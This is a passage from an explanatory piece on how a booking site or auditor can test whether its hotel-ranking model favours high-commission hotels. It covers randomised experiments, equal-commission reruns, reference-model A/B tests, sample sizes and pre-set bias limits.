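A deployer can avoid many of these uncertainties by choosing at random which hotels get a lower commission. Hotel quality then can't explain a difference between the groups, except by chance. The experiment has to last long enough for new labels to accumulate and for the site to retrain its model, and hotels may respond by changing their prices.

When the site has withheld commission from the model, it has to vary rates between groups that the model's inputs distinguish, such as whole brands. Suppose every hotel in a chain pays a commission of 20, and the site lowers the rate to 10 for a random half of them. If the model's inputs include the brand but don't identify individual hotels, the model will learn the new average of 15 and lower all of the chain's scores by 5. The two halves will still rank equally, so the experiment will show no effect, even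 though commission is influencing the model.

Positions in a list also depend on one another. If a lower commission moves one hotel from first to second place, its rival moves from second to first. The difference between them changes by two positions, although each moved by only one.

The site can test for bias without changing real contracts by repeating the whole development process on stored data. It makes a copy of its records in which every booking earns the same commission, then rebuilds the labels, retrains the candidate models and selects a winner by the usual rules. If the original process rewarded user value plus commission, the independent overtakes the chain in the rerun. If revenue plays no part in the process, both runs will produce the same ranking apart from random variation in training.

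This rerun can't detect favouritism that a model learned from old clicks and reviews, because those are the same in both runs. It also misses favouritism that comes from targets that stand in for revenue, such as sales value or watch time, unless the site replaces those as well.

The deployer can also randomise the model version, as in the A/B tests that the SEC's withdrawn draft suggested. Some visitors see the live ranking and others see one from a reference model built without revenue signals. This comparison shows directly how the two rankings affect visitors. The test can miss a bias that both models share, for example if the deployer trained them on the same distorted clicks.

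### A test plan for a deployer

A booking site that says it has withheld commission data from its recommender could start with the checks Haupt proposes. It would publish how strongly each feature is associated with commission, in place of ownership in Haupt's version. It would show randomised rankings to a tiny share of visitors, such as 0.01 percent, and use their behaviour to predict how each item would perform in each position. It would then test whether its declared ranking rule reproduces the lists visitors see.

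With 10 million searches a day, this would give 1,000 randomised searches a day. The earlier comparison of two hotels needed about 3,400, which would take three to four days even if every randomised search included both hotels. Smaller sites and individual towns would need to randomise a larger share of searches. The check on the declared rule is especially useful for finding handwritten boosts. The feature check is weaker because it examines features one at a time and can miss combinations such as brand and location. Haupt's outcomes are clicks and purchases, so the site should also measure how guests' stays turned out.

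The site would then compare its live ranking with several alternatives:

| Alternative ranking | Possible source of bias | Result that counts against the site |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own list, before later rules | Handwritten rules and boosts | The live list moves high payers up |
| A full rerun with equal commissions | Labels, targets and choice of model | High payers rank lower in the rerun |
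| A model trained only on randomised searches | Clicks from old rankings | High payers rank lower and guests do as well or better |
| A reference model with a satisfaction target and no revenue-based selection | Sales value and other substitutes for revenue | Guests do better while commission income falls |

The site should also repeat the ordinary training process several times without changing the data. If two identical runs typically differ by one position, a difference of half a position in the equal-commission rerun could easily be chance. For the same reason, testers should ask a conversational assistant each question many times.

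The site should measure satisfaction after the stay, complaints, refunds, repeat visits and commission. It should calculate these per visitor, not per booking, because a ranking could produce a few very happy guests while most visitors leave without finding a room. These tests need a lot of traffic. If 4 percent of visitors to one version have a satisfactory stay and 4.1 percent of visitors to the other do, the site needs about 310,000 visitors in each group before the difference reaches two standard errors.

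The reference model may improve guests' stays simply because it is more accurate. Evidence of self-serving bias is stronger if the live ranking also earns more commission and gives better positions to hotels that pay more. A high R² or a correlation between position and commission is a good reason to run these tests, but neither is enough to reject the site's claim.

The site should decide in advance how much bias it would accept, because a small enough test will almost always find nothing significant. Suppose it promises that the difference between high and low commissions will move a hotel by no more than one position on average. If the test estimates a shift of 0.4 positions with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.2, the result does not support the promise, since the true effect could be above the limit. An interval from 0.1 to 0.7 around the same estimate would support it, even though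 some bias remains.

An outside auditor should hold the commission records, choose the random groups and check that the tested model is the live one. The site also needs to repeat the tests after major retraining, since new labels can bring the bias back even if the list of inputs stays the same.
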